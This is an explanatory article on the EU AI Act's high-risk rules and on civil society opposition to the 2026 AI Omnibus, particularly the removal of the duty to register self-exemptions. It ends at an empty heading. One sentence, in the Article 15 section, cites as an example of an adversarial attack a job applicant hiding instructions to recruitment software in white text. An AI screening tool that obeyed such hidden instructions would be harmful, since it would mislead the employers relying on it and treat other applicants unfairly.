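# Civil society opposition to the European Parliament's 2026 changes to the AI Act's high-risk rules

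## How the 2024 AI Act regulates high-risk systems

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a bill, the AI Omnibus, to delay some parts of the Act and rewrite others. Digital rights, consumer, medical and equality organisations warned that the bill and some of the European Parliament's March 2026 amendments would weaken protection for the people whom AI systems assess. The dispute ended in July 2026 with an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the Act's high-risk rules by twelve to sixteen months but kept, in shortened form, a public registration duty that the Commission had wanted to delete.

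### Risk levels and the two routes into the high-risk class

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its requirements depend mostly on what a system is used for, and much less on the technology inside it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview groups these uses into four levels. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the 2026 amendment added a ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only under the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The third level covers systems whose makers or users must meet transparency requirements. Under Article 50, for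 instance, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The fourth level, minimal or no risk, covers everything else.

These levels can overlap, so a high-risk tool that chats with people is also subject to the Article 50 duties. The high-risk label does not determine whether a use is lawful, since a system may meet every requirement of the AI Act and still break data protection law.

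Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk (the European Commission's *Article 6* page has the pre-amendment wording). One is through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as welfare and credit, policing, migration and border control, and courts and elections. Only the listed uses count, so Annex III covers software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that detects financial fraud. The Commission may add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

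The other route to high-risk status is Annex I, a list of EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. To qualify, an AI system must be either a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of one, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Annex I has two sections, and most of the AI Act's direct requirements do not apply to products in Section B, which is why a product's section became a matter of dispute in 2026.

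### What the provider must do

Suppose a software company sells employers a program that reads job applications, scores each applicant against the advertised post and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Annex III covers this program because the employment uses it lists include systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". According to its recitals, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies such systems as high-risk because they can shape careers and livelihoods, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination by sex, age, disability, ethnic origin or sexual orientation.

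The software company is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system professionally. Under Article 25, an employer takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands the system as its own, substantially modifies it, or turns a general-purpose chatbot that was not sold for recruitment into a tool for sorting applicants.

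Most of the obligations fall on the provider, and they begin well before the first sale. Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management process throughout the product's life. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, act on them, and update its assessment as evidence comes in from customers. One risk with a CV-screening tool is that it marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, including many mothers and people who have been ill. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading further, when the score was designed only to rank applications. Before sale, the company must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, which the company itself judges in the first instance.

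Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test the tool to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must also look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. If the tool learned from ten years of hiring decisions at a bank that mostly hired men, the company would have to find and correct that pattern. The data must also suit the geographical setting in which customers will use the tool, so the company would have to check whether CVs from one country are a fair basis for ranking applicants in another.

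The company must also prepare technical documentation under Article 11 that lets an authority check compliance. It covers what the tool optimises for, where the training data came from, how accurate the tool is for particular groups, and dated and signed test reports. The company must keep this documentation for ten years. Under Article 12, the tool must log events automatically while it runs, and the company must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An investigator with good logs could reconstruct how the tool treated an applicant who complains. It is less certain how good the logs will be, because the Act prescribes minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. For a hiring tool, it requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

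Article 13 also requires the company to give the employer instructions that state the tool's accuracy, its known limits and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. Article 14 requires human oversight, partly through the tool's design. The recruiter must be able to understand what the tool can and cannot do, stay alert to the tendency to trust its ranking (which the Act calls automation bias), overrule it in a particular case, and stop it. A screen that showed only the top ten candidates, with no way to see the others, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

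Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The attacks it lists include inputs designed to make a model err. An applicant who hides instructions to recruitment software in white text on a white page is attempting such an attack. The company must also maintain a quality management system covering all of these requirements, with written procedures and clear lines of responsibility. It must monitor the tool after sale, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool if it turns out not to comply.

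The Act's technical requirements for a CV ranker include no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum accuracy rate, and no test of whether data is representative enough. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write, should fill much of that gap, because a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Their late arrival became a central argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

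Before the first sale, the company must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. For CV tools, and for every other Annex III use except biometrics, the provider does this without an outside assessor. Under the "internal control" procedure prescribed by Article 43, the company verifies its own quality management system, examines its own documentation, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. Biometric systems may need an independent assessor, called a notified body. Most products covered through Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own sectoral law.

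Because providers assess their own systems, safeguards that depend on anyone else matter more. A hiring tool faces few outside checks, and they come late. Anyone can read its database entry, and a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) can request its technical documentation. Article 6(3) also allows a provider to decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk, as long as it registers that self-exemption in the database. The Commission proposed removing this registration duty.

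### What the deployer must do

The employer has fewer duties than the software company. Under Article 26, it must use the tool according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor how the tool performs. If women began to disappear from the shortlists and the employer had reason to think the tool put their rights at risk, it would have to suspend use and inform both the software company and the market surveillance authority.

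Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system into the workplace. A broader rule covers job applicants. It requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Applicants may also complain to the authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of the decision, though critics argued in 2026 that these rights fall short.

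The fundamental rights impact assessment sounds as if it ought to cover hiring in general, and it doesn't. As the European Parliament and Council wrote Article 27, it binds public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that buys the CV tool needs no such assessment. A city council that buys the same tool does. Before first use the council would have to set out:

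- how the tool fits into its recruitment process, and how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect, and the specific harms they might suffer;
- who will oversee the tool, and what the council will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The council sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The council may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. It must also register its use of the tool in the EU database, and it may not use the tool if the provider has not registered it. These rules don't apply to the supermarket, so an applicant's protection depends partly on who is hiring.

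### The original timetable

The Act's rules start in stages. Under Article 113 of the 2024 text, the bans were to apply six months after entry into force, and the rules for general-purpose AI models (the large models on which other companies build products) after twelve. Article 6(1), the Annex I route, "and the corresponding obligations" were to apply after thirty-six months, and all other rules after twenty-four. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* both give 2 August 2026 as the general date, which covered Annex III systems, and 2 August 2027 as the date for Annex I systems.

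Some summaries give a single start date for all the high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives 2 August 2026, but that was the initial date only for Annex III systems. The date for Annex I systems was 2 August 2027. The final law postponed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. Counting from the single date makes the Annex I delay appear to be twenty-four months, double the true figure.

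The start date also determines which systems the high-risk rules cover. Under Article 111, the rules would apply to a system already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design changed significantly after that date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. A CV tool for private employers that went on sale in July 2026 would have stayed outside the rules indefinitely if its maker left it unchanged.

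### How the EU amends a law, and who objected

Only the Commission can propose a law amending the Act. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then agrees on a negotiating mandate. In Parliament, the responsible committees vote on a report, and the plenary, made up of all members, votes on Parliament's position. Negotiators from the three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, after which Parliament and the Council each hold a final vote.

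According to Niestadt, the AI Omnibus was proposed on 19 November 2025, the Council agreed its mandate on 13 March 2026, and the committee vote followed on 18 March, by 101 to 9 with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted its amendments on 26 March, in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). These amendments were a negotiating position, not yet law. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, according to the text that the European Parliament and Council (2026) prepared for signature, and the new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III deadline. The Omnibus took a little over four months to get from the Council's position to publication, whereas the 2024 Act took nineteen, according to the chronology at European Sources Online.

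Five organisations appear repeatedly among the critics. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of European digital rights groups. Access Now, which campaigns on digital rights worldwide, published the February 2026 letter that asked legislators to restore the registration duty. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, objected from the start, and Joshua Franco of its technology programme warned that the changes would further weaken transparency requirements that were "already weak". BEUC, the umbrella body for national consumer organisations, said the Commission's proposals went far beyond the "targeted modification" of existing law. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what people can do once an AI system has harmed them.

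## November 2025: the Commission's proposal and the objections to how it was made

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the AI Omnibus alongside a second bill, the Data Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law), the ePrivacy rules on online tracking and several other data laws. Many early critics attacked the two bills together, so it is not always clear how much of their opposition concerned AI.

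Both bills came out of a wider programme to cut administrative burdens. The Commission had promised to reduce them by 25% for all businesses, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by 2030. In 2025 it proposed ten omnibus packages on subjects from the environment to defence, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critical analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank.

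### What the Commission proposed, and why

The most urgent reason for the bill was that preparations for the high-risk rules were late. The Commission's proposal cited missing harmonised standards and guidance, and delays in naming the national authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. In August 2026, companies might have had no agreed measure of accuracy and, in some countries, no regulator to consult. In a consultation from April to June 2025, AI developers named the lack of standards, guidance and similar tools as their main obstacle, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis that accompanied the two bills.

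The Commission proposed tying the start dates of the high-risk rules to the standards. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable tools were available, and to Annex I systems twelve months after. If that confirmation never came, the rules would apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems on 2 August 2028.

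Late standards explain the postponement, but they don't explain the permanent changes in the rest of the bill:

- Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI. The Commission and member states would have to encourage such training instead, although people who oversee high-risk systems would still need it.
- Small mid-caps would gain concessions that the Act reserved for smaller firms, including simpler technical documentation and special consideration when authorities set fines.
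- Providers and deployers of any AI system or model could, under safeguards, process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.
- Providers would no longer have to register their self-exemptions in the EU database.
- The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It would also supervise most systems whose provider had made the underlying general-purpose model.
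- Companies could test more kinds of high-risk system in real conditions, and the AI Office would run an EU-level sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, from 2028.

The Commission relied on an argument about competitiveness, drawn largely from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy. In Niestadt's summary, accumulated rules lower productivity by raising compliance costs and making it harder for new firms to enter a market. National leaders had made the same argument, and in October 2025 the European Council asked the Commission to simplify legislation further, including digital law. Whether the argument holds for the AI Act is disputed. Niestadt cites researchers who think some of the Act's transparency requirements may hamper innovation, and others who expect it to increase public trust and give companies the legal clarity to innovate with more confidence.

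### How the Commission calculated the savings

The Commission put a price on four changes for businesses:

| Change | Calculation | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End of the staff training duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later start for high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Concessions for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
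| End of the registration duty | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

These add up to about €429.5 million a year, the maximum that Niestadt reports. The Commission's own total is €297.2 to €433.2 million. Its upper end is slightly higher because it includes some €3.7 million for public authorities, which would need 62 fewer staff if the AI Office took over part of their supervision. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission advertised a much larger figure for the whole digital package, up to €5 billion by 2029.

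The training figure makes up about half of the highest estimate for businesses and three quarters of the lowest, and it is shaky. The EU has 1.65 million companies with ten or more employees, and 13.5% of them use AI. The Commission multiplied the resulting 222,750 companies by a saving of €1,000 each, which was a guess. It had surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to meet some of the Act's requirements early, and 36% of respondents put the extra annual cost of the training duty at between zero and €10,000. The Commission reasoned that the average must be far lower, because nearly half the respondents had more than 750 employees and because companies train staff anyway, so it chose "up to" €1,000. With an average of €200, the saving would fall below €45 million. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out every company with fewer than ten employees. The Commission's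 original impact assessment didn't cover the training duty, because Parliament and the Council added it later.

The saving from delay depends on how much more compliance would cost without standards. The original assessment put providers' costs at €100 to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. The Commission assumed that missing standards would add 34%, again based on the AI Pact survey. It did not show its working, but 34% is exactly the average one gets by using the midpoint of each band of answers, 80% for the open-ended top band, and zero for the 40% of respondents who gave no figure. Leaving those respondents out would give about 57%, so the estimate may well be too low. It is also based on very few companies, since the survey drew 44 responses and the percentages for this question fit either 15 or 30 answers. The Commission lists the saving as recurring every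 year, but it can last only until the standards arrive.

None of these figures subtracts the costs of the changes. The Jacques Delors Centre points out that companies which had prepared for August 2026 might have to adapt again, and that governments can hardly promote AI training without spending money. Ending the registration duty might save each company €100 while making enforcement more expensive. Under the Better Regulation Toolbox, the Commission's handbook for preparing laws, officials should weigh savings against indirect costs and lost benefits. The Commission did not try to quantify those costs and losses, so its total is a rough estimate of what some companies might save and cannot show whether the bill would leave the EU better off.

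### The letters of July and November 2025

On 3 July 2025, months before the bill appeared, nearly 50 chief executives called for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, including obligations for high-risk systems. The Commission was then unwilling to offer a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”*.

Within a week, on 9 July, 52 organisations, experts and academics replied with an open letter urging the Commission to enforce the Act in full, as EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025) records. BEUC, CDT Europe, EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) drafted the letter, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). The signatories opposed a "stop the clock" mechanism and any reopening of the text,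 both of which the Commission proposed four months later.

Drafts of the two bills had leaked by November, and on 13 November, six days before the Commission published the bills, a much larger group issued a joint statement. The version in Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* has 127 signatories, including digital rights groups, trade unions, disability and anti-racism networks, environmental groups and consumer organisations. The signatories accused the Commission of dismantling protections under the label of "technical streamlining", through "rushed and opaque processes", and called the plans the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. They asked it to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act, the GDPR or the ePrivacy rules, to enforce existing law, and to involve civil society and affected communities meaningfully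 in the process.

The number of signatories varies between documents. The copy in EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025) has the same text but opens "We 133", so six more organisations had evidently joined. A later open letter, Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, refers to "over 133 civil society organisations and leading experts" who had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act. The 133 matches EDRi's count for the November statement, but the mention of experts probably comes from the July letter, which individuals had also signed. Adding the 52 to the 133 would count several groups twice, including EDRi, ECNL and CDT Europe, because they signed both.

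These numbers are only a rough guide to opposition to the AI Omnibus itself, because much of the November statement was about data protection and tracking, and its signatories were reacting to leaks. Their main points about AI, that the Commission would delay parts of the Act and end the registration duty, were correct.

### The case against the procedure

On the day the Commission published the bills, Franco (2025) objected in *Why Civil Society Is Sounding the Alarm on the EU's Omnibus Rollback* that the Commission was changing laws that protect people without first asking how AI systems harm them. Franco's example was a Danish system for detecting benefit fraud. Amnesty found that it flagged people with foreign links or "unusual" households, and so disproportionately targeted people from migrant backgrounds. An assessment of a bill that delays rules for such systems would need to cover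 its effects on the people they flag as well as on the companies that sell them.

An impact assessment compares different ways of solving a problem, including leaving the law alone, and estimates their effects on everyone concerned. The Commission did not produce one for the AI Omnibus. Niestadt explains that the Commission's Better Regulation rules require one when it expects a proposal to have a major impact, and whenever it "has a choice between alternative policy options". An agreement between the three EU institutions also makes an assessment the general rule for initiatives in the Commission's annual work programme, which included the omnibus bills. In September 2025 Parliament had urged the Commission to prepare an assessment for every legislative proposal.

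The Commission replied that its amendments were "technical in nature". It argued that legislators had already settled the underlying rules, so it had no policy options to meaningfully test and compare. It said the accompanying staff document would give Parliament, the Council and the public its reasoning, stakeholders' views and the expected savings.

This description is fair for parts of the bill. Letting an assessment body file one application instead of two is a technical change, and so is a new set of codes for classifying such bodies. The description is much harder to accept for the start date, because there were several ways to change it. In the same staff document, the Commission listed alternatives that businesses had suggested: a year without penalties, postponement until standards were ready, or different dates for different sectors. The Council and Parliament later preferred another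 option, fixed dates. The Commission also had choices over staff training, where it could have limited the duty to larger companies or defined it more clearly.

The Commission was also inconsistent about the effect on rights. In the proposal, it wrote that it did not expect the amendments to change the Act's impact on fundamental rights, but in the staff document it conceded that a later start "could delay the attainment of the positive effects on the protection of fundamental rights". It judged the delay proportionate because applying the rules on time might be practically impossible or extremely expensive. The Jacques Delors Centre therefore overstates slightly when it writes that the Commission considered no negative impacts. But the Commission gave this one only a few sentences and did not estimate how many people the delay would affect or how badly.

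Critics also objected to the consultations, which Niestadt calls "quite brief". The call for evidence on the digital package ran for four weeks, from 16 September to 14 October 2025, and the finished bills appeared five weeks later. Companies and business associations sent 63% of the 512 responses, while NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations together sent 13%. Anyone could respond, and the Commission had already held longer consultations that spring, including one that covered difficulties with the AI Act, but at that point there was no concrete plan to comment on. The responses also gave limited support for rewriting the law. According to the Commission, stakeholders of all kinds wanted a targeted approach without a major overhaul, and many smaller firms asked for guidance and practical help rather than legal changes.

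The "reality checks" drew particular suspicion. These are small meetings in which officials ask companies how a law works in practice. The one on the AI Act took place online on 16 September, the day the call for evidence opened, and lasted two and a half hours. The AI Office selected ten company participants, one of whom presented the wider views of a business association, and invited two civil society organisations. Participants complained that nobody knew what a "sufficient" level of AI literacy was, and one company put the cost of training its staff at €100,000 to €150,000. The Commission later cited the meeting as evidence for replacing the training duty.

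Campaigners saw this as part of a pattern. The European Environmental Bureau's *Open Letter Pro regulation Declaration* (2026) reported that companies and business associations accounted for 69% of meetings with members of Commissioners' private offices, and NGOs for 16%. Those figures cover every policy area, so they reveal little about the AI Omnibus. The proposal's list of consultations is more relevant, because it leaves out the Advisory Forum, which the AI Act provides for so that industry, researchers and civil society can advise the Commission. The Commission wrote that, beyond the consultations it listed, it had relied mainly on internal analysis.

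The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has supported a similar objection to an earlier bill, Omnibus I, which cut back sustainability rules for companies. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Ombudsman made a preliminary finding that shortcomings in the Commission's preparation of that bill amounted to maladministration. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (July 2025) had already cited an Ombudsman case, 983/2025/MAS, in a footnote. The finding on Omnibus I is a useful precedent for the critics because the Commission again moved quickly and without a full assessment on the AI Omnibus. However, it is not a ruling on the AI Omnibus, and the Ombudsman cannot strike down a law.

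The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law, but the missing impact assessment would not be enough on its own. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Court has held that legislators can sometimes do without a formal assessment if they have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The Centre sees the greatest legal risk in the Data Omnibus, which would narrow the definition of personal data and people's right to see the data held about them. The critics' procedural case against the AI Omnibus is therefore stronger as a complaint about poor lawmaking than as grounds for annulment. The Commission had real choices to make about the timetable and staff training, and its own rules called for it to compare the options.

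### The study of industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that investigate lobbying, looked into where the Commission's wording came from. Their *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (January 2026) compares the text of the two bills with consultation responses, position papers and letters from technology companies and their associations. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), industry positions closely matched seven of the eight changes they examined. The two groups concluded that insurers had probably influenced the eighth, on automated decisions under the GDPR, more than technology companies had.

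Three of the eight changes concern the AI Act. Dot Europe, an association whose members include large technology companies, had asked that providers with a justified self-exemption not have to register, and the Commission proposed this. Google had asked for permission to use sensitive data for bias correction "across all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and the Commission proposed something very close. The proposed delay matched the requests less closely. The associations CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope both wanted at least twelve months after standards or other tools became available, but the Commission proposed six months for Annex III systems. Meta wanted the Act paused while legislators reformed it.

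Matching texts can't prove that lobbying caused the changes. Public authorities and smaller firms also worried about the timetable, and the Commission may have reached the same conclusion without Google's influence. The researchers also started from changes the Commission had made and then looked for companies that wanted them, which made matches more likely. They did not count the requests the Commission turned down. For example, the Commission did not propose abolishing the registration databases altogether, as DigitalEurope wanted, or changing the threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models, as some large companies wanted. A fuller test would compare how many of each side's demands succeeded.

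The two groups are not neutral either. Both had signed the November statement, and they describe the bills as "an early Christmas present" for President Trump and "his tech oligarchs". They also exaggerate when they write that the Commission would remove any possibility of public oversight of self-exemptions. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and give it to national authorities on request. DigitalEurope (2026) responded to the study in February to clarify its positions.

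Some of the best evidence for the study's argument comes from the Commission's own staff document. There the Commission wrote that stakeholders had complained in the call for evidence about the burden of registering self-exempted systems, and that they had frequently asked for wider use of sensitive data. Both requests ended up in the bill. This was a normal and open use of consultation, but NGOs and trade unions had used the same call to warn against lowering the Act's protections. The Commission followed the companies on both points without fully assessing how the changes would affect anyone else.

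### Who supported the bill

Supporters of the bill had different reasons and demands. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, considered the delay necessary and welcomed the wider use of sensitive data. But it wanted fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 instead of a floating start date. It also asked for existing systems to get twelve extra months to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content, rather than the six the Commission had offered.

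SME United, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, took the opposite view on dates. It wanted the rules to start only once standards and official guidance were available, because its members needed to rely on them. A firm of twenty people is more likely than a large company to need a standard that explains what "sufficiently representative" data means, because a large company can pay lawyers to work it out. The lobbying study, which focuses on the largest technology companies, mostly misses this reason for delay.

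Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, also found the extra time reasonable and welcomed the expansion of sandboxes and real-world testing. He was less sure that the Commission had "an overarching digital strategy" behind its amendments.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body of employers, workers and other civil society groups, broadly endorsed the AI Omnibus on 18 March 2026. It backed the link between deadlines and standards and the simpler paperwork for mid-sized companies. Unlike the Commission, it thought self-exemptions should not remain purely internal, and it called for a procedure to register them or notify national authorities where necessary.

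## February 2026: the 60-signatory letter on public registration

Ending the registration duty was the smallest item in the Commission's table of savings, but on 10 February 2026, three days before Parliament's deadline for amendments, 60 organisations and individuals published an open letter solely about it. They wanted legislators to keep the duty, which makes companies declare publicly when they have exempted their own systems from the high-risk requirements. Its importance depends on how much room the Act gives companies to exempt themselves and how often they are likely to do so wrongly.

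### When a provider may exempt its own system

Article 6(3) makes an exception for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". In the 2024 wording published by the European Commission, a provider can rely on this exception if its system is meant for any one of four kinds of task. In recruitment they might look like this:

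- A narrow procedural task, such as copying degrees and dates from CVs into a standard form.
- Improving the result of human work that is already complete, such as correcting the grammar of a recruiter's interview report.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A program might flag that a recruiter scored this month's applicants more harshly than last month's, but it may not replace or influence the recruiter's finished assessment without proper human review.
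- Preparing for an assessment, such as translating CVs so that a recruiter can read them.

One of these is enough, unless the system profiles people, in which case it is always high-risk. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. The CV-screening tool does this when it scores applicants against an advertised post, so its provider cannot exempt it, even if a recruiter reads every application and makes every decision.

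The provider also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the tool into parts. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines make an exception only for "genuinely separable components" that do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A program that copies degrees and dates into a form would probably qualify if the company sold it separately, but probably not if it were the first stage of the ranking tool.

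Nobody has to approve an exemption in advance. The provider writes down its assessment before the system goes on sale and hands it to a national authority on request. Under Article 80 of the 2024 text, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system, and a provider that misclassified it to escape the requirements faces a fine.

Campaigners had opposed this arrangement from the beginning. The Commission's original draft of the Act treated every system with a listed use as high-risk, but Parliament and the Council each added an exemption. In September 2023, 118 organisations demanded its removal in Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. They objected that a company would decide for itself whether the law applied to it. Parliament's version at the time required the provider to notify a national authority,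 which then had three months to respond. The 2024 Act has no such waiting period, only the duty to register. By 2026, many of the same groups were defending that duty as the main outside check on the exemption.

### What the 2024 Act made public

Article 49(2) requires a provider that exempts its system to register both itself and the system in the EU database before sale. The list of required information, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* reproduces, has nine items:

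| Subject | Required information |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Contact details of the provider, of anyone who files on its behalf and of its authorised representative |
| What the system is | Trade name; intended purpose |
| Why it is exempt | The condition in Article 6(3) that applies; a short summary of the grounds |
| Where it stands | Whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled; the member states where it is available |

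The final law dropped the summary of grounds and the list of member states. The 2024 entry already contained much less than the one for a high-risk system, which also includes a description of the system's data and operating logic, the declaration of conformity and, for most uses, the instructions.

The database must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. A researcher could therefore download every public entry and count exemptions by purpose, condition or country. The main gap is in policing, migration, asylum and border control. Only the Commission and designated national authorities can see entries in these areas, and providers need not give the condition they rely on for an exemption or their grounds, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). With or without the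 Commission's bill, the public would have learned nothing from the database about an exempted tool for assessing asylum claims.

Suppose the company behind the CV-screening tool overlooks the profiling rule and exempts the tool as preparatory, reasoning that it merely prepares a list and the recruiter decides. If the company had to register the tool, anyone could find an entry that names it, describes its purpose as scoring and ranking job applicants, and gives "preparatory task" as the reason it is not high-risk. A trade union lawyer or rival company familiar with Article 6(3) could spot the mistake and complain to the authority.

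Under the Commission's proposal, the same reasoning would stay in the company's files. The authority could ask for it, but would first have to learn that the tool existed and that the company had exempted it. Rejected applicants could not easily alert the authority. The AI Act's duty to inform people applies only to high-risk systems, so an employer who accepted the company's classification would see no reason under the Act to tell applicants that software had ranked them.

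Registration would still not catch every mistake. None of the nine items requires a company to say whether its system profiles people, and a company could describe a ranking tool as something that "supports recruitment workflows". Having to summarise its grounds for the exemption makes it harder for the company to be this vague. The duty to register an exemption applies only to providers who rely on Article 6(3), so it does not cover companies that decide their product is not AI or that its use is not on the Annex III list.

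### The letter and its signatories

Access Now's letter, *A call to EU legislators*, was addressed to members of Parliament, the member states' representatives and two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath. Its signatories asked them to reject paragraphs 6, 14 and 32 of the proposal, which together would have removed the registration duty from Articles 6(4) and 49(2) and from the annex that lists the required information.

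The letter asked for less than some of its signatories did elsewhere. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), published the next day, EDRi said legislators should reject the whole bill or, failing that, repair it in several places. Because the letter addressed a single provision, legislators who supported the delay could agree to it without abandoning the rest of the bill. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), BEUC also asked for registration to stay.

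The copy of *A call to EU legislators* published by epicenter.works has a numbered list of 60 signatories, made up of 52 organisations and eight individuals. The individuals are mostly academics, and three are from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The organisations include digital rights groups, consumer and disability organisations, an alliance of investors, and trade unions such as the European Public Service Union and Austria's younion. One of the 52, Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, is a public body.

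On 4 March the compliance consultancy Nemko Digital incorrectly reported a coalition of "over 60 civil society organizations" in *Coalition Urges EU to Protect AI Act Transparency* (2026). The letter had 60 signatories, including eight individuals and a state ombud. EDRi had correctly described the group as 60 civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals.

No parliamentary committee had voted on the bill by the time of the letter, so the signatories were criticising the Commission's text rather than Parliament's position. Parliament and the Council both restored registration in March.

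### The three harms the signatories predicted

The signatories expected market surveillance authorities to lose track of how many companies exempt themselves. They imagined 3,000 exemptions in one country and six in another, a difference that would suggest companies or authorities were reading the rules differently. Without a database, nobody would notice. Authorities could still demand a company's assessment, but that power would be of limited use without a list of the companies that had exempted themselves.

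The example is less persuasive. A company that sells throughout the EU will normally classify a product once, so different national totals might only reflect where companies sell. And 3,000 exemptions in one country would be about twice the number of companies the Commission expected to be affected in the entire EU. The database would be more useful for comparing similar products. If five makers of CV-screening tools classified them as high-risk and a sixth claimed an exemption, an inspector would know to check the sixth first.

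The signatories' second prediction was that an invisible exemption would create a "perverse incentive" to avoid the requirements, and that careless companies would then undercut responsible ones. The European Commission puts the maximum cost of compliance at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for systems that need verification. A company that wrongly exempts its hiring tool could save that money while its rivals pay.

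But the incentive exists whether or not companies register. Registration adds only about €100 to the cost of an exemption, but it makes cheating more likely to be discovered, particularly by competitors, who can recognise a bad exemption and have a commercial reason to report it. A company determined to cheat could also ignore the database, but it would then have broken a simple rule and could no longer argue that "preparatory" was hard to interpret.

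Finally, the signatories predicted that the public, including civil society groups, would be unable to find out which providers had exempted themselves, and that affected people would lack the information to challenge an exemption. This is their strongest argument, because the Commission offered the public nothing in place of the database. But the letter, like the lobbying study, went too far. It called the resulting exemption "completely opaque and unaccountable", although authorities could still have demanded a provider's reasons. The letter omits both that power and the profiling rule, so a reader relying on it alone might think that any company could exempt any system it liked.

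### What the €100 leaves out

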